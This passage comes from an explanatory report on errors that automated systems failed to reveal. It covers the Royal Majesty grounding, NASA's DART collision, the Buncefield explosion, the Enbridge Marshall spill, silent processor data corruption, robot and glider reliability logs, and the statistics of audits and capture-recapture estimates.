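The autopilot didn't read the marker for invalid data because of how two manufacturers had interpreted the same industry standard. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions or stop sending. Nobody had told the company that this receiver would switch to dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, found no code for dead reckoning in the part of the standard that identifies a receiver's mode. Its receiver therefore kept labelling the data as GPS and relied on that marker to signal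 the change. Either choice was defensible for a device on its own, but together they left the console displaying a position with no sign that its source had changed.

The officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant. They had seen the letters on earlier voyages, when buildings or the ship's own structure blocked the antenna, but all testified that they did not see them on this voyage. They plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS receiver, and each plotted position was on the route.

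The ship also carried an independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The navigator had compared the two receivers at about 12:30 pm on the first day, before the GPS receiver lost its signals, and found them within about a mile of each other. The chief officer testified that he compared them again at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day and that they were still only about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the outcome, because if the error grew steadily, it would have been about 14 miles by then. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, said that he did not use Loran-C to check the GPS.

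Another independent instrument measured the depth of the water. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. In the hour before the grounding, the ship crossed shoals shallow enough in places to have triggered the alarm at its normal setting.

There were also clues outside the ship. At about 6:45 pm the chief officer saw an object on radar when and where he expected the buoy that marks the start of the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from checking by eye. The object was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one, which marks the edge of the Nantucket shoals. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and that he had seen it on radar. He did not say that he had been unable to confirm which buoy it was.

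After dark, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Radio towers on Nantucket carry red lights that ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He did not find the next buoy but twice told the master that he had seen it. He later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed the buoy. Fishermen who noticed a cruise ship in an unusual place tried to radio it, but their warning never got through. A few minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. The master ran to the bridge only when the ship lurched. He switched on a second radar and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away.

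The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) concludes that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions and sounded an alarm when they differed. It adds that a systematic study of how each component could fail would probably have revealed the weakness beforehand.

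### Disagreements that software resolved the wrong way

Unlike the Royal Majesty's software, which never detected a disagreement, NASA's DART spacecraft detected one about every three minutes, but its response made the disagreement worse. DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was a $110 million mission to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. NASA launched it on 15 April 2005, and it hit the satellite less than 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission.

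According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft constantly estimated its own position and speed and compared them with its sensor readings, which is a residual test. If the difference became too large, the software reset by discarding its estimate and starting again from the main GPS receiver's measurements. But that receiver's speed measurement was always wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. Left uncorrected, that error puts the position out by 108 metres in three minutes. Each reset therefore introduced a new error, which grew until it triggered the next reset.

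The software could still have corrected its estimate if it had given more weight to later measurements. After each measurement, it moved the estimate part of the way towards the new value, and a setting called the gain determined how far. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the estimate is wrong by 10 metres and the measurements are correct. After two measurements, a gain of 0.5 cuts the error to 2.5 metres, while a gain of 0.05 leaves it at about 9 metres. DART's engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch because simulations suggested that this would improve performance at close range. When the investigators analysed pre-flight test data using the original, higher gain, the cycle of resets stopped.

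Testing had missed the problem because the simulated GPS receiver measured speed perfectly. Most of the team thought the navigation software did not use the receiver's speed reading, so the receiver's testers saw no need to correct the speed error or include it in the simulation. Under the written requirements, the software had to tolerate a speed error of up to 2 metres a second, but an error of less than 1 metre a second was enough to make it fail.

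DART wasted fuel by repeatedly firing its thrusters to correct its course, because its navigation data were wrong. Ground staff noticed irregularities in the navigation and then saw how much fuel it was using. They could not intervene, because NASA had built DART without any way to receive commands, to show that it could operate alone.

The collision also involved a failed switch between navigation systems. DART navigated by GPS at long range and was supposed to switch to a laser sensor that measured distance when it got close to the satellite. The software made the final switch only if the spacecraft passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor continued to supply the satellite's direction but not its distance, and the spacecraft steered straight towards the satellite.

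DART also had a collision-avoidance system, which activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact. It failed because it used the same navigation data as the rest of the spacecraft. At the moment of impact, those data indicated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was backing off at 0.3 metres a second, when it was moving forward at 1.5. Nobody knew at the time that DART had hit anything. Nearly four minutes later, DART began its programmed departure because its computer had calculated that the fuel was almost gone, although about 30% was left.

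The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision-avoidance sensor completely separate from the main navigation sensors. They also criticised the team's analysis of possible failures, which had considered what would happen if a navigation component stopped working but not if it worked badly.

Software on a lunar lander made the opposite mistake in April 2023. The Japanese company ispace found that its lander's measured altitude had jumped as it crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped away. The reading was correct, but it was so far from the software's estimate that the software treated the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on. The lander descended as though the surface were close, ran out of fuel while still kilometres up, and crashed.

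DART's software accepted a bad reading, while the lander's rejected a good one. Both programs could detect that two values disagreed, but not which was wrong. Engineers have good reason to reject readings that look impossible, because a lander that accepted every altitude reading would have no protection against a faulty altimeter. Identifying the wrong value takes a third source of information that doesn't share an error with either of the others.

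### Safeguards that were already broken

A backup may also stop working before anyone needs it, as happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for sites with major accident hazards, describes how petrol overflowed from a storage tank on 11 December 2005 and caused a huge explosion.

On the evening of 10 December, petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the control room display showed the same level from then on while the real level kept rising. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used its reading, so none could sound. The tank overflowed at 5:37 am. At the pipeline's rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, which increased only near the end, about 1.4 million litres would have flowed in between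 the gauge sticking and the overflow.

A level reading that stays the same while a tank is filling is a sign that something is wrong, but the supervisors would have had trouble spotting it. The screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack, behind four others. Staff elsewhere controlled the flow in this pipeline, and the supervisors had no reading of it. They did not know that it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. There is also evidence that they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. They usually relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full.

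Software could have checked the tank's level against the filling data for the operators. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the two did not match. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot already had a similar function. An operator entered how the level in a tank was supposed to change, and the system could raise an alarm if the level did not change that way. The function does not appear to have been set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and operators had not been using it as intended.

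The last safeguard was a separate switch near the top of the tank, designed to sound an alarm and close the pipeline valves automatically. It failed because a padlock was missing. Staff tested the switch by moving a lever, and afterwards a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. The supplier never explained this to the installer, whose staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever either stayed in a position that disabled the switch after each test or was free to drop into one.

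The gauge and the switch broke for different physical reasons, so engineers would usually call them independent. Their independence didn't help, because the switch was already out of action when the gauge stuck. A backup that is disabled for six months of the year without anyone knowing will be unavailable in about half of all emergencies, however reliable it is the rest of the time. A calculation that multiplies the failure rates of two working devices omits this undetected downtime.

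The depot's staff knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times in about three months before the accident. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, who never definitively found the cause. They did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. One supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because he was losing confidence in the gauge. The supervisors tolerated the sticking gauge partly because they did not know that the existing backup switch did not work.

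Members of the public and tanker drivers were the first to notice the white cloud of vapour spreading from the tank. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 am, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

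An accident at NASA's 70-metre radio antenna in Goldstone, California, followed a similar pattern. The antenna is part of the Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft. NASA (2026) reports that after an electrical problem in September 2025, the control system gave a wrong reading of how far the dish had turned, and nobody noticed. The next day, while the dish was tracking the Juno spacecraft, this error triggered a series of automatic stops. While trying to find out why the dish kept stopping, operators accidentally bypassed software and hardware safeguards.

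The dish then turned too far, straining its cables and breaking water pipes, which flooded the building. The operators tried to move the dish to its parking position as a precaution, but because it was already past its limit, this turned it further the wrong way. A hydraulic system should have prevented the dish from over-rotating whatever the software did. But an earlier, undocumented incident had disabled it, and staff had not tested it properly for an unknown length of time. NASA expects the repairs to cost between $4.1 million and $4.6 million.

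### Seventeen hours of alarms

The control room at Buncefield received no alarm about the rising petrol, while staff controlling an oil pipeline in Michigan received many alarms and explained them away for 17 hours.

The pipeline, Line 6B, belonged to the Canadian company Enbridge, which ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. It burst in a wetland near the town of Marshall at 5:58 pm on 25 July 2010. About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of crude oil escaped. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the cost at more than $767 million. Operators pumped 81% of the escaped oil into the broken pipe during two attempts to restart it.

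The instruments were working, but people misinterpreted them. The pipe burst in the last minute of a planned shutdown, when an operator would expect pressures to change. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and within five minutes the leak-detection software, which compares how much oil enters and leaves the pipeline, raised another. The analyst responsible for the software attributed this alarm to "column separation", a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full of liquid. Column separation can set off a leak alarm, but it usually happens where a pipeline changes height, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat.

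The leak alarm then cleared by itself. The software cancels such alarms after a shutdown because the oil has stopped flowing, so its clearing did not show that the pipe was intact. But the two operators on duty told investigators that they stopped worrying when it cleared. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero overnight. The next shift's lead and operator said that nobody told them about the alarms when they arrived.

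The new shift restarted the pipeline at 4:04 am, and the leak alarms returned. Enbridge required operators to stop pumping if they could not clear a column separation within 10 minutes, but the shift lead and the analyst told the operator to continue, and a colleague pointed to a draft procedure that allowed more time. The operator soon wondered aloud whether the pipe had drained or was leaking. After about an hour, he reported that oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only about 71,000 gallons. The shift lead told him to shut the pipeline down.

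When the shift leads and their supervisor discussed the missing oil, the analyst said it was filling the empty part of the pipe. He called the leak alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, since he dismissed evidence of a leak by assuming column separation, the explanation that was in doubt. As long as everyone shared that assumption, they would dismiss further leak alarms for the same reason.

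The supervisor suggested trying again, and the operator pumped oil for another half hour. The pressure just downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch (psi). "Something about this feels wrong," he told a colleague at the terminal, who had also raised the possibility of a leak.

On the third shift, an operator looked back through the data and found the sudden drop in pressure during the original shutdown. A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager did not think so, saying that nobody had phoned and that people would notice and smell a rupture. But residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched the area with a gas detector that probably could not detect the oil unless it was very close to the source, and dispatchers told later callers that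 the fire department had already investigated. The manager agreed to a third restart. Before it began, a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 am to report oil in a creek, and Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the rupture within minutes.

Canada's National Energy Board also concluded that Enbridge had repeatedly misread the alarms and failed to follow approved procedures. The monitor raised alerts, so the rupture does not meet the definition of an unnoticed error, but the result was much the same because the people who received the alerts did not know what was wrong.

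### A label that stopped anyone digging

Enbridge had also held information about the cracks in the pipe for five years. In 2005 a contractor, PII, sent an ultrasonic inspection tool through Line 6B to look for cracks. The tool recorded 7,257 features, including six on the section that later burst. A junior analyst at PII classified all six as "crack-field", meaning groups of cracks. During a final quality check, a supervisor changed them to "crack-like", the category for single cracks.

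The change mattered because Enbridge had different rules for the two categories. It would schedule a crack-field feature for excavation if its longest crack was at least 2.5 inches or its depth was 25% to 40% of the pipe wall's thickness. It would excavate a crack-like feature only if its depth was more than 40% of the wall's thickness or a calculation predicted that the pipe would fail below 796 psi, the pressure it had withstood in an earlier test. None of the six features met the rules for crack-like features, so Enbridge left the section in the ground. After the accident, PII re-examined its data and decided that all six should have been classified as crack-field features. The largest was 51.6 inches long and included a 3.5-inch crack, long enough to require excavation under the crack-field rules. The mislabelled pipe in the glovebox would likewise be handled under the wrong rules.

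Enbridge calculated the pipe's strength using the inspection tool's wall thickness of 0.285 inches. But the pipe had been made with a 0.25-inch wall, and PII did not intend the tool's figure as an accurate local measurement. The tool also generally measured a crack's depth from the bottom of any shallow corrosion, not from the pipe's original surface. PII told investigators that it had never explicitly informed Enbridge of this.

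A separate inspection in 2004 had found corrosion up to 0.087 inches deep where the pipe later burst. The 2005 inspection measured the largest crack feature at 0.063 inches deep. If the deepest corrosion and the deepest crack were at the same spot, together they went through 0.15 inches of metal, or 60% of a 0.25-inch wall. Enbridge had recorded the crack as no more than 25% of the wall's thickness. It calculated that all six features would hold at more than 796 psi, but the highest pressure at the upstream pumping station just before the pipe burst was 486 psi.

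NTSB (2012) recommended that Enbridge add a safety margin for the uncertainty in crack measurements when deciding where to dig. Such a margin would help if the tool measured a crack badly, but it might not help if the crack was labeled wrongly, because a different rule would then apply.

### Errors that people could and could not see

The accidents do not divide neatly into errors that nobody could see and errors that people saw but misunderstood. Most of them involved both.

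| Accident | What was wrong | Check that did not prevent it | What people could not see | What was visible but not understood or acted on | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Position, by about 17 miles | Comparison of two positions based on the same compass and speed log | At the main console, that the GPS receiver had lost its satellites | Unexpected lights, a missing buoy, pale water ahead | The grounding |
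| DART, 2005 | Distance and speed relative to the satellite | Collision avoidance that used the same navigation data | The collision itself | Odd navigation data and high fuel use, which ground staff saw but could not correct | Analysis after the mission |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Level of petrol in the tank | Three alarms on the stuck gauge and a disabled backup switch | That the switch could not work | A level that stopped rising, and a gauge that had often stuck before | A vapour cloud |
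| Marshall, 2010 | Explanation for the alarms, and the classification of cracks five years earlier | Leak alarms that staff dismissed, and excavation rules applied to the wrong category | From the control room, the damaged pipe | Leak alarms, very low pressure, missing oil | A phone call from a gas company worker |
| ispace lander, 2023 | Altitude | A filter that rejected the correct reading | To the lander's software, which of two altitudes was right | A jump in altitude that the software took for a sensor fault | The crash and the flight data |
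| Goldstone antenna, 2025 | How far the dish had turned | Safeguards that operators bypassed by accident, and a broken hydraulic limit | That the hydraulic limit did not work | Repeated automatic stops | Flooding and the investigation that followed |

The two kinds of error need different remedies. An alarm that compared the GPS and Loran-C positions would have given the Royal Majesty's officers information that their console did not show. The staff at Marshall had already dismissed several leak alarms and would probably have dismissed another. They needed something that did not depend on the leak software, such as a person at the site or a rule about when to stop pumping that they actually followed. The disabled switch at Buncefield needed a better test that ended by confirming that the switch was ready to work.

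Training could have helped people understand some of the visible clues, but it would not have given DART's ground staff a way to send commands. Experiments on automation complacency may help explain why people stop checking equipment that has usually been right, but the accident reports show that some people kept questioning it. Enbridge's pipeline operator suspected a leak, and the supervisor at Buncefield asked for another switch. Enbridge's procedures let the operator shut the pipeline down whenever he thought safety required it, but he told investigators that he assumed the shift leads knew at least as much as he did.

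### What accident reports leave out

An unnoticed error normally gets a long public investigation only if it causes serious harm. At the time of the DART mission, NASA reserved its most detailed investigations for failures that cost the government more than $1 million. If the Royal Majesty's officers had spotted the red lights, checked the Loran-C and steered back to the shipping lanes, the NTSB would have had no accident to investigate, even though the navigation error had lasted more than a day.

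This makes it impossible to tell from accident reports how often such errors happen. According to the NTSB's 1995 letter, STN Atlas had sold 260 of its navigation systems, and more than 200 were in use. To estimate a rate, one would also need to know how many had a GPS receiver that could switch to dead reckoning, how often the receivers did so, and how often someone noticed. The 14 times the Buncefield gauge stuck without causing a disaster are in the public record only because investigators looked for them after the explosion.

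Accident reports also tend to make safeguards look worse than they are. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed completely on the voyage to Boston, but the master testified that it had usually sounded on earlier occasions when the GPS signal was poor and the position jumped about. A jump made the two positions that the alarm compared differ, while a clean switch to dead reckoning did not. A list of accidents would include only the kind of GPS fault that the alarm missed.

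Hindsight is a separate problem, because someone who knows the outcome can pick out the clues that pointed to it and overlook those that pointed elsewhere. The chief officer's radar contact appeared when and where he expected the buoy, and on a normal voyage it would have been the right buoy. A clue should be judged by how often it also appears when nothing is wrong. The red lights were a strong clue by that standard, because they are not normally visible from ships in the lanes. A single leak alarm at Marshall was weaker, particularly if most such alarms came from column separation. One of the operators had used the draft procedure for column separation earlier that year, so the staff did not just invent the condition as an excuse on the night.

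Evidence from before the outcome was known is less open to this objection. Recordings captured the pipeline operator's doubts while he was still pumping, and the request for another switch at Buncefield came before the explosion. The case against the Royal Majesty's officers relies more on what they said afterwards, when their jobs and reputations were at stake. The second officer admitted that he had misinformed the master, which makes his account more believable on that point, but nobody can confirm whether the chief officer looked at the Loran-C at 5 pm.

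Claims about what would have prevented an accident also vary in strength. DART's investigators tested the original gain setting on recorded data and found that it broke the cycle of resets. The NTSB's view that a comparison with Loran-C might have prevented the Royal Majesty's grounding is a judgement. It is reasonable, since the Loran-C showed the right position afterwards, but it assumes that the officers would have responded properly to the alarm.

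Outsiders cannot always check the investigators' work. NASA published only a 10-page overview of the DART report because the full version contained export-controlled information. NASA also removed proprietary and private material from the antenna report. British regulators held back some of what they knew about Buncefield until the criminal cases had finished, more than four years after the explosion.

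None of these investigations concerned a robot that uses a learned model to recognise objects, so they provide little evidence of how often such a robot would mislabel a pipe. To find out how often any safeguard works, an investigator would also need records of all the voyages, deliveries and restarts in which nothing went wrong.

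## What the records of systems in service show

Accident reports start from damage that someone noticed. Records of systems in daily use also include errors that did little harm, but only those that someone found. How the errors were found therefore matters as much as how many were recorded.

### A software assistant that turned an error into news

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of hidden failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed, owns and runs on a single Mac. Many of its roughly 40 scheduled jobs gather information, summarise it with large language models and send the results as chat messages. Wu relied on automatic checks to catch mistakes: 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 "governance" checks, which compare the system with written rules.

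Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had gone wrong while every automatic indicator looked normal. The errors stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by what hid the error.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves in an unexpected way | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A standard Mac tool stopped at some malformed text and disabled a monitoring program for a week |
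| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, none of them right, and ran without its filter for five days |
| The error message gets lost or loses its meaning | 5 | "Free quota used up" became "502 Bad Gateway" by the time it reached Wu |
| A program invents plausible output | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone forgets a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

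One malformed character in text from the web led an assistant to report a crisis. A nightly job uses a language model to extract interesting points from about 290 notes, stores the points, and then asks a model to find themes that connect them. The malformed character interrupted the program while it was writing a request, and the incomplete request returned the error message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The program sent error messages through the same channel as results, so the next step stored them as points from the notes. The model that looked for themes then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models), and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest.

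Every component had worked as intended. The finished text gave no sign that it was based on error messages, just as the label "scrap metal" in the glovebox looks the same whether the picture was clear or blurred. The most important of Wu's repairs added only three characters to the code, to send error messages to a separate channel.

People found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's messages and noticing that something seemed wrong, such as a shallow digest or an analysis that had not arrived the day before. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu included only hidden failures, which excludes errors that a test caught in time. Reading the output caught errors that thousands of tests had missed, but the figures don't show that it works better than testing in general.

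Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the governance checks already in place could have prevented them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would mostly or entirely stop 13 of the 15 from happening again.

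Sixty-seven of the checks had never worked. A mismatch in the name of a data field made them run empty code, so they passed every time for months. Wu discovered this only by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing that the check still passed. In the 60-day failure, a backup could not reach an external disk because the Mac's security settings blocked access. The same settings blocked several of the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as "normal". A robot could cause the same confusion if its software recorded "no radiation found" both when the level was low and when the detector was off.

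This evidence all comes from one author's study of one system. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, an AI model that also helped build the assistant and drafted the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. Wu accepts that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output. The count omits failures that were still hidden in June, so the true maximum may be longer than 60 days. A digest is also easier to check than a robot's work, because Wu could read everything the assistant produced, whereas a remote operator sees only what the telemetry includes.

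### Processors that give wrong answers

The failures Wu described had usually left an error signal somewhere in the system, even if nobody saw it. But a defective processor can cause a program to produce a wrong result and still finish normally, with no error signal at all. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Engineers at Meta and Google published reports on it in 2021.

About one in 1,000 machines seems to corrupt data without any sign of an error. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers store data, attributes this figure to Meta. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate a similar rate for chips at Google, with a range from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. They treat these figures as minimums because their tests may miss some defective chips.

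A defective chip produces wrong results only occasionally. In Google's tests, the median was one wrong result in about 1,200 hours of checking. The same program may produce the right result on its next run because the chip's voltage, temperature and internal state have all changed.

Mitra and colleagues report how Google found the defective machines among one widely used type of server, counting both those that crashed and those that gave wrong answers. Tests in the few days before the servers started work found 12%, so the other 88% went into service before anyone knew they were defective. Later tests, on machines that were idle or out of service, found 29%. Suspicious signs such as crashes revealed another 49%, and checks that engineers had built into important services found the last 10%. These percentages do not show which method works best, because each method could find only the machines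 that the previous ones had missed.

Crashes can help engineers find silent errors. A processor contains several cores, which work separately, and a defect usually affects just one. Google therefore looks for machines in which a single core accounts for most of the operating system's crashes. More than 70% of the cores it identified this way also silently produced wrong answers.

Google's tests often found fewer and fewer defective chips over time, which suggested that few were left, but further testing then found many more. When Google sent selected chips back to their makers for analysis, the makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them.

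One way to test a processor is to make it do each calculation twice and compare the answers. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) found in *ITHICA* that this can detect even a permanent defect, because the processor often doesn't make the same mistake both times. They illustrate this with a simulated processor whose fault makes it treat a number as ready before it has arrived. When the processor multiplies two numbers, it uses zero in place of the missing one. When it repeats the multiplication a moment later, the number has arrived and the answer is right, so the comparison exposes the error.

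Vavelidou and colleagues tried the method on more than 3,000 Google servers that were already suspected or known to be defective, and it detected errors on 100 of them. In a smaller group that they studied closely, both answers were wrong in different ways in 24% of the detected errors. The method cannot detect a defect that produces the same wrong answer every time. Programs that checked their arithmetic this way took about 2.2 times as long to run.

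Short tests rarely reproduced the errors. Of the defective servers that Vavelidou and colleagues examined in detail, only one repeated its error when they ran the affected instruction on its own. Most made the error only when running a long program. A robot with a defective processor could therefore pass a brief self-test every morning.

The evidence for the effect on robots comes from simulation. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues changed a single bit in the calculations of a simulated drone. An error in the step that builds a picture of the surroundings did less harm than one in planning or control. The picture contains a lot of overlapping information, so its correct parts can make up for one wrong point, but a planned path has little such overlap. Sometimes the drone took a longer route, which an operator might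 attribute to an obstacle. The experiment used one brief error, whereas a defective chip keeps producing errors.

A company with a few robots would struggle to learn about defective chips from its own records. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and each of 20 robots has one comparable chip, there is only a 2% chance that any of the robots has a defective one. Google can study the problem because it has millions of servers.

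### What deployment logs count

Robot operators often measure reliability by counting how many times a person had to step in. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a four-legged inspection robot that worked at a robotics test facility and in the hall that houses the JET fusion reactor, both in Oxfordshire. In its log, an intervention is any change a person made to the system, though normal use, such as adding an extra mission, is classed as minor.

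| | Test facility, 2023 | JET, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of deployment | 49 days | 35 days |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Time spent on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Minor interventions | 12 | 10 |
| Other interventions | 13 | 6 |
| Published average time between other interventions | 78 hours | 140 hours |
| Mission time per other intervention | 1 hour | 3.25 hours |

The published averages include hours when the robot was idle. The last row divides only the mission time by the number of interventions, which makes the robot look less reliable, although some problems can also occur while a robot is idle.

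Neither measure includes errors that nobody noticed. If the robot had recorded a wrong temperature and walked on, nobody would have stepped in, and the average would have been better than if someone had spotted the mistake. *AutoInspect* also reports that the robot successfully performed 673 of 730 inspection tasks at the test facility. Success here means that the robot reached the place and took the reading or picture, so the figure does not show whether the readings were right.

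The log does include a cause that the team found only later. At the test facility, they had to restart all the software three times without knowing why. At JET the following year, they noticed that one program sometimes shut down all the others when an operator reconnected to the robot, and they suspect that this had also made the earlier restarts necessary. But the restarts themselves had been obvious at the time.

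The robot took 60 pictures of the same electronics board at JET, and nine chosen at random afterwards look almost identical. This is good evidence that the robot kept returning to the same place, though a position error repeated on every visit would also produce matching pictures.

A log can itself contain errors. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports a field test of a robot team for lunar exploration in which the robots were logged as not contributing to the mission 52% of the time. One robot's activities had been labelled wrongly, and excluding that robot lowered the figure to 37.8%.

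A robot's log of its work is not enough to measure how often it misses something. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot patrolling a residential area missed fewer than 5% of hazards. To support a figure like that, someone has to find enough hazards by other means. A robot that misses 5% of hazards still has a 4.8% chance of finding 59 in a row, so even if the robot found every hazard, a tester would need about 59 of them to be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 5%.

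An underwater glider is a slow vehicle that moves by changing its buoyancy and can stay at sea for months. Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, collected reports on 205 glider missions by 12 European laboratories. Technical problems ended 63 of the missions early, and leaks were the most common cause. The laboratories chose the causes from a list on an online form, and Brito and colleagues assumed that these diagnoses were correct. The causes of four failures were unknown.

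Brito and colleagues estimate the chance of completing a mission by multiplying together the shares of gliders that get through each successive period. Suppose ten gliders set out, one breaks down in the first month, and crews then recover five others as planned. If one of the remaining four breaks down in the second month, the estimated chance of lasting two months is 9/10 × 3/4, or about 68%. The five recovered gliders count as survivors for the first month and then drop out of the calculation. They estimated that a deep-diving glider had about an even chance of completing a 90-day mission.

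A glider counts as a survivor in these statistics if it keeps operating until its planned recovery, even if its salt sensor has been drifting since the first week. The laboratories may well have found such errors when they analysed the data, but there was no reason for the form to cover them unless the mission had ended early.

Brito (2015) reports in *Risk and reliability analysis of Autosub 6000 autonomous underwater vehicle* that this British research vehicle had 110 faults in 68 missions over five years, but only eight missions ended early. A log of the early endings alone would have made the vehicle seem far less troublesome than it was. The crew may have known about many of the faults at the time, so the total is not a count of unnoticed errors. Full fault lists like this one are hard to obtain. Griffiths, Brito and colleagues (2009) noted in *Reliability of two REMUS-100 AUVs based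 on fault log analysis* that operators of underwater vehicles had shared little information, unlike operators of unmanned aircraft.

Errors are hardest to record when every measurement is correct. Suppose a robot inspects an electrical substation and measures strong vibration at a transformer, but the vibration comes from roadworks outside the fence. The sensor is accurate, the robot is in the right place and the mission finishes on time. The error arises when an engineer or a program takes the vibration as a sign of the transformer's condition. If the roadworks last for months, the high readings may come to look normal. If the transformer then develops a fault just as the roadworks finish, the total vibration may hardly change.

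### Why a large number of records hides errors

An inspection robot that takes 100 readings a day produces 36,500 a year, far more than an engineer would want to check one by one. Summaries don't help much in finding rare errors, because if one reading in 10,000 is twice as high as it should be, the average rises by only about 0.01%. Short trials are also likely to miss such errors. At the same error rate, the 730 inspection tasks at the *AutoInspect* test facility would have had only a 7% chance of including at least one error.

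The usual way to look for unnoticed errors is an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of records. Suppose the error rate is one in 10,000 and the auditor checks 1,000 records. The chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the audit has just under a 10% chance of finding an error, even if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance falls to about 5%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a perfect auditor would have to check about 30,000 records.

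Finding no errors in an audit of 1,000 randomly sampled records makes a high error rate unlikely. If 0.3% of all records were wrong, an auditor who caught every error in the sample would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an error rate just under 0.3% would leave almost 3,000 mistakes in a million records.

An auditor who knows where to look is much more likely to find an error. If all the errors fall in one tenth of the records, such as pictures taken through the clouded part of a window, the rate in that tenth is one in 1,000. Checking 1,000 of those records gives a 63% chance of finding an error. Google applies this principle when it searches for cores with many crashes. However, the auditor learns little about the rest of the records from such a sample, and it does not help with errors in places where nobody thought to look.

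When a computer can do the checking, it can check everything. Storage systems often keep a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, and calculate it again later to see whether the data have changed. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 41-month study by the storage company NetApp, which covered 1.53 million disk drives. The study found more than 400,000 mismatches. The disk controller had missed about 30,000 of them, which were found only during "scrubbing", a routine check of all the stored data. But a checksum can reveal only that data have changed since the computer stored them, so the substation robot's misleading vibration readings would always pass.

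### Estimating what two audits missed

Two auditors who check the same records separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose auditor A finds 30 errors, auditor B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 30 errors, or 40%. If B is just as good at finding the errors that A missed, then B's 20 errors are about 40% of the total, so the total is about 50. The two auditors have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different errors between them, so about 12 remain.

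The general formula is

total ≈ (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both.

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many turn up in a later catch. When the method is used for errors, the estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. With eight errors in common instead of 12, it would be 75, and with 15 it would be 40.

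The formula works only if B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. The estimate will be too low if the auditors share their findings, because their lists will overlap more, and too high if they divide the records between them, because their lists will hardly overlap.

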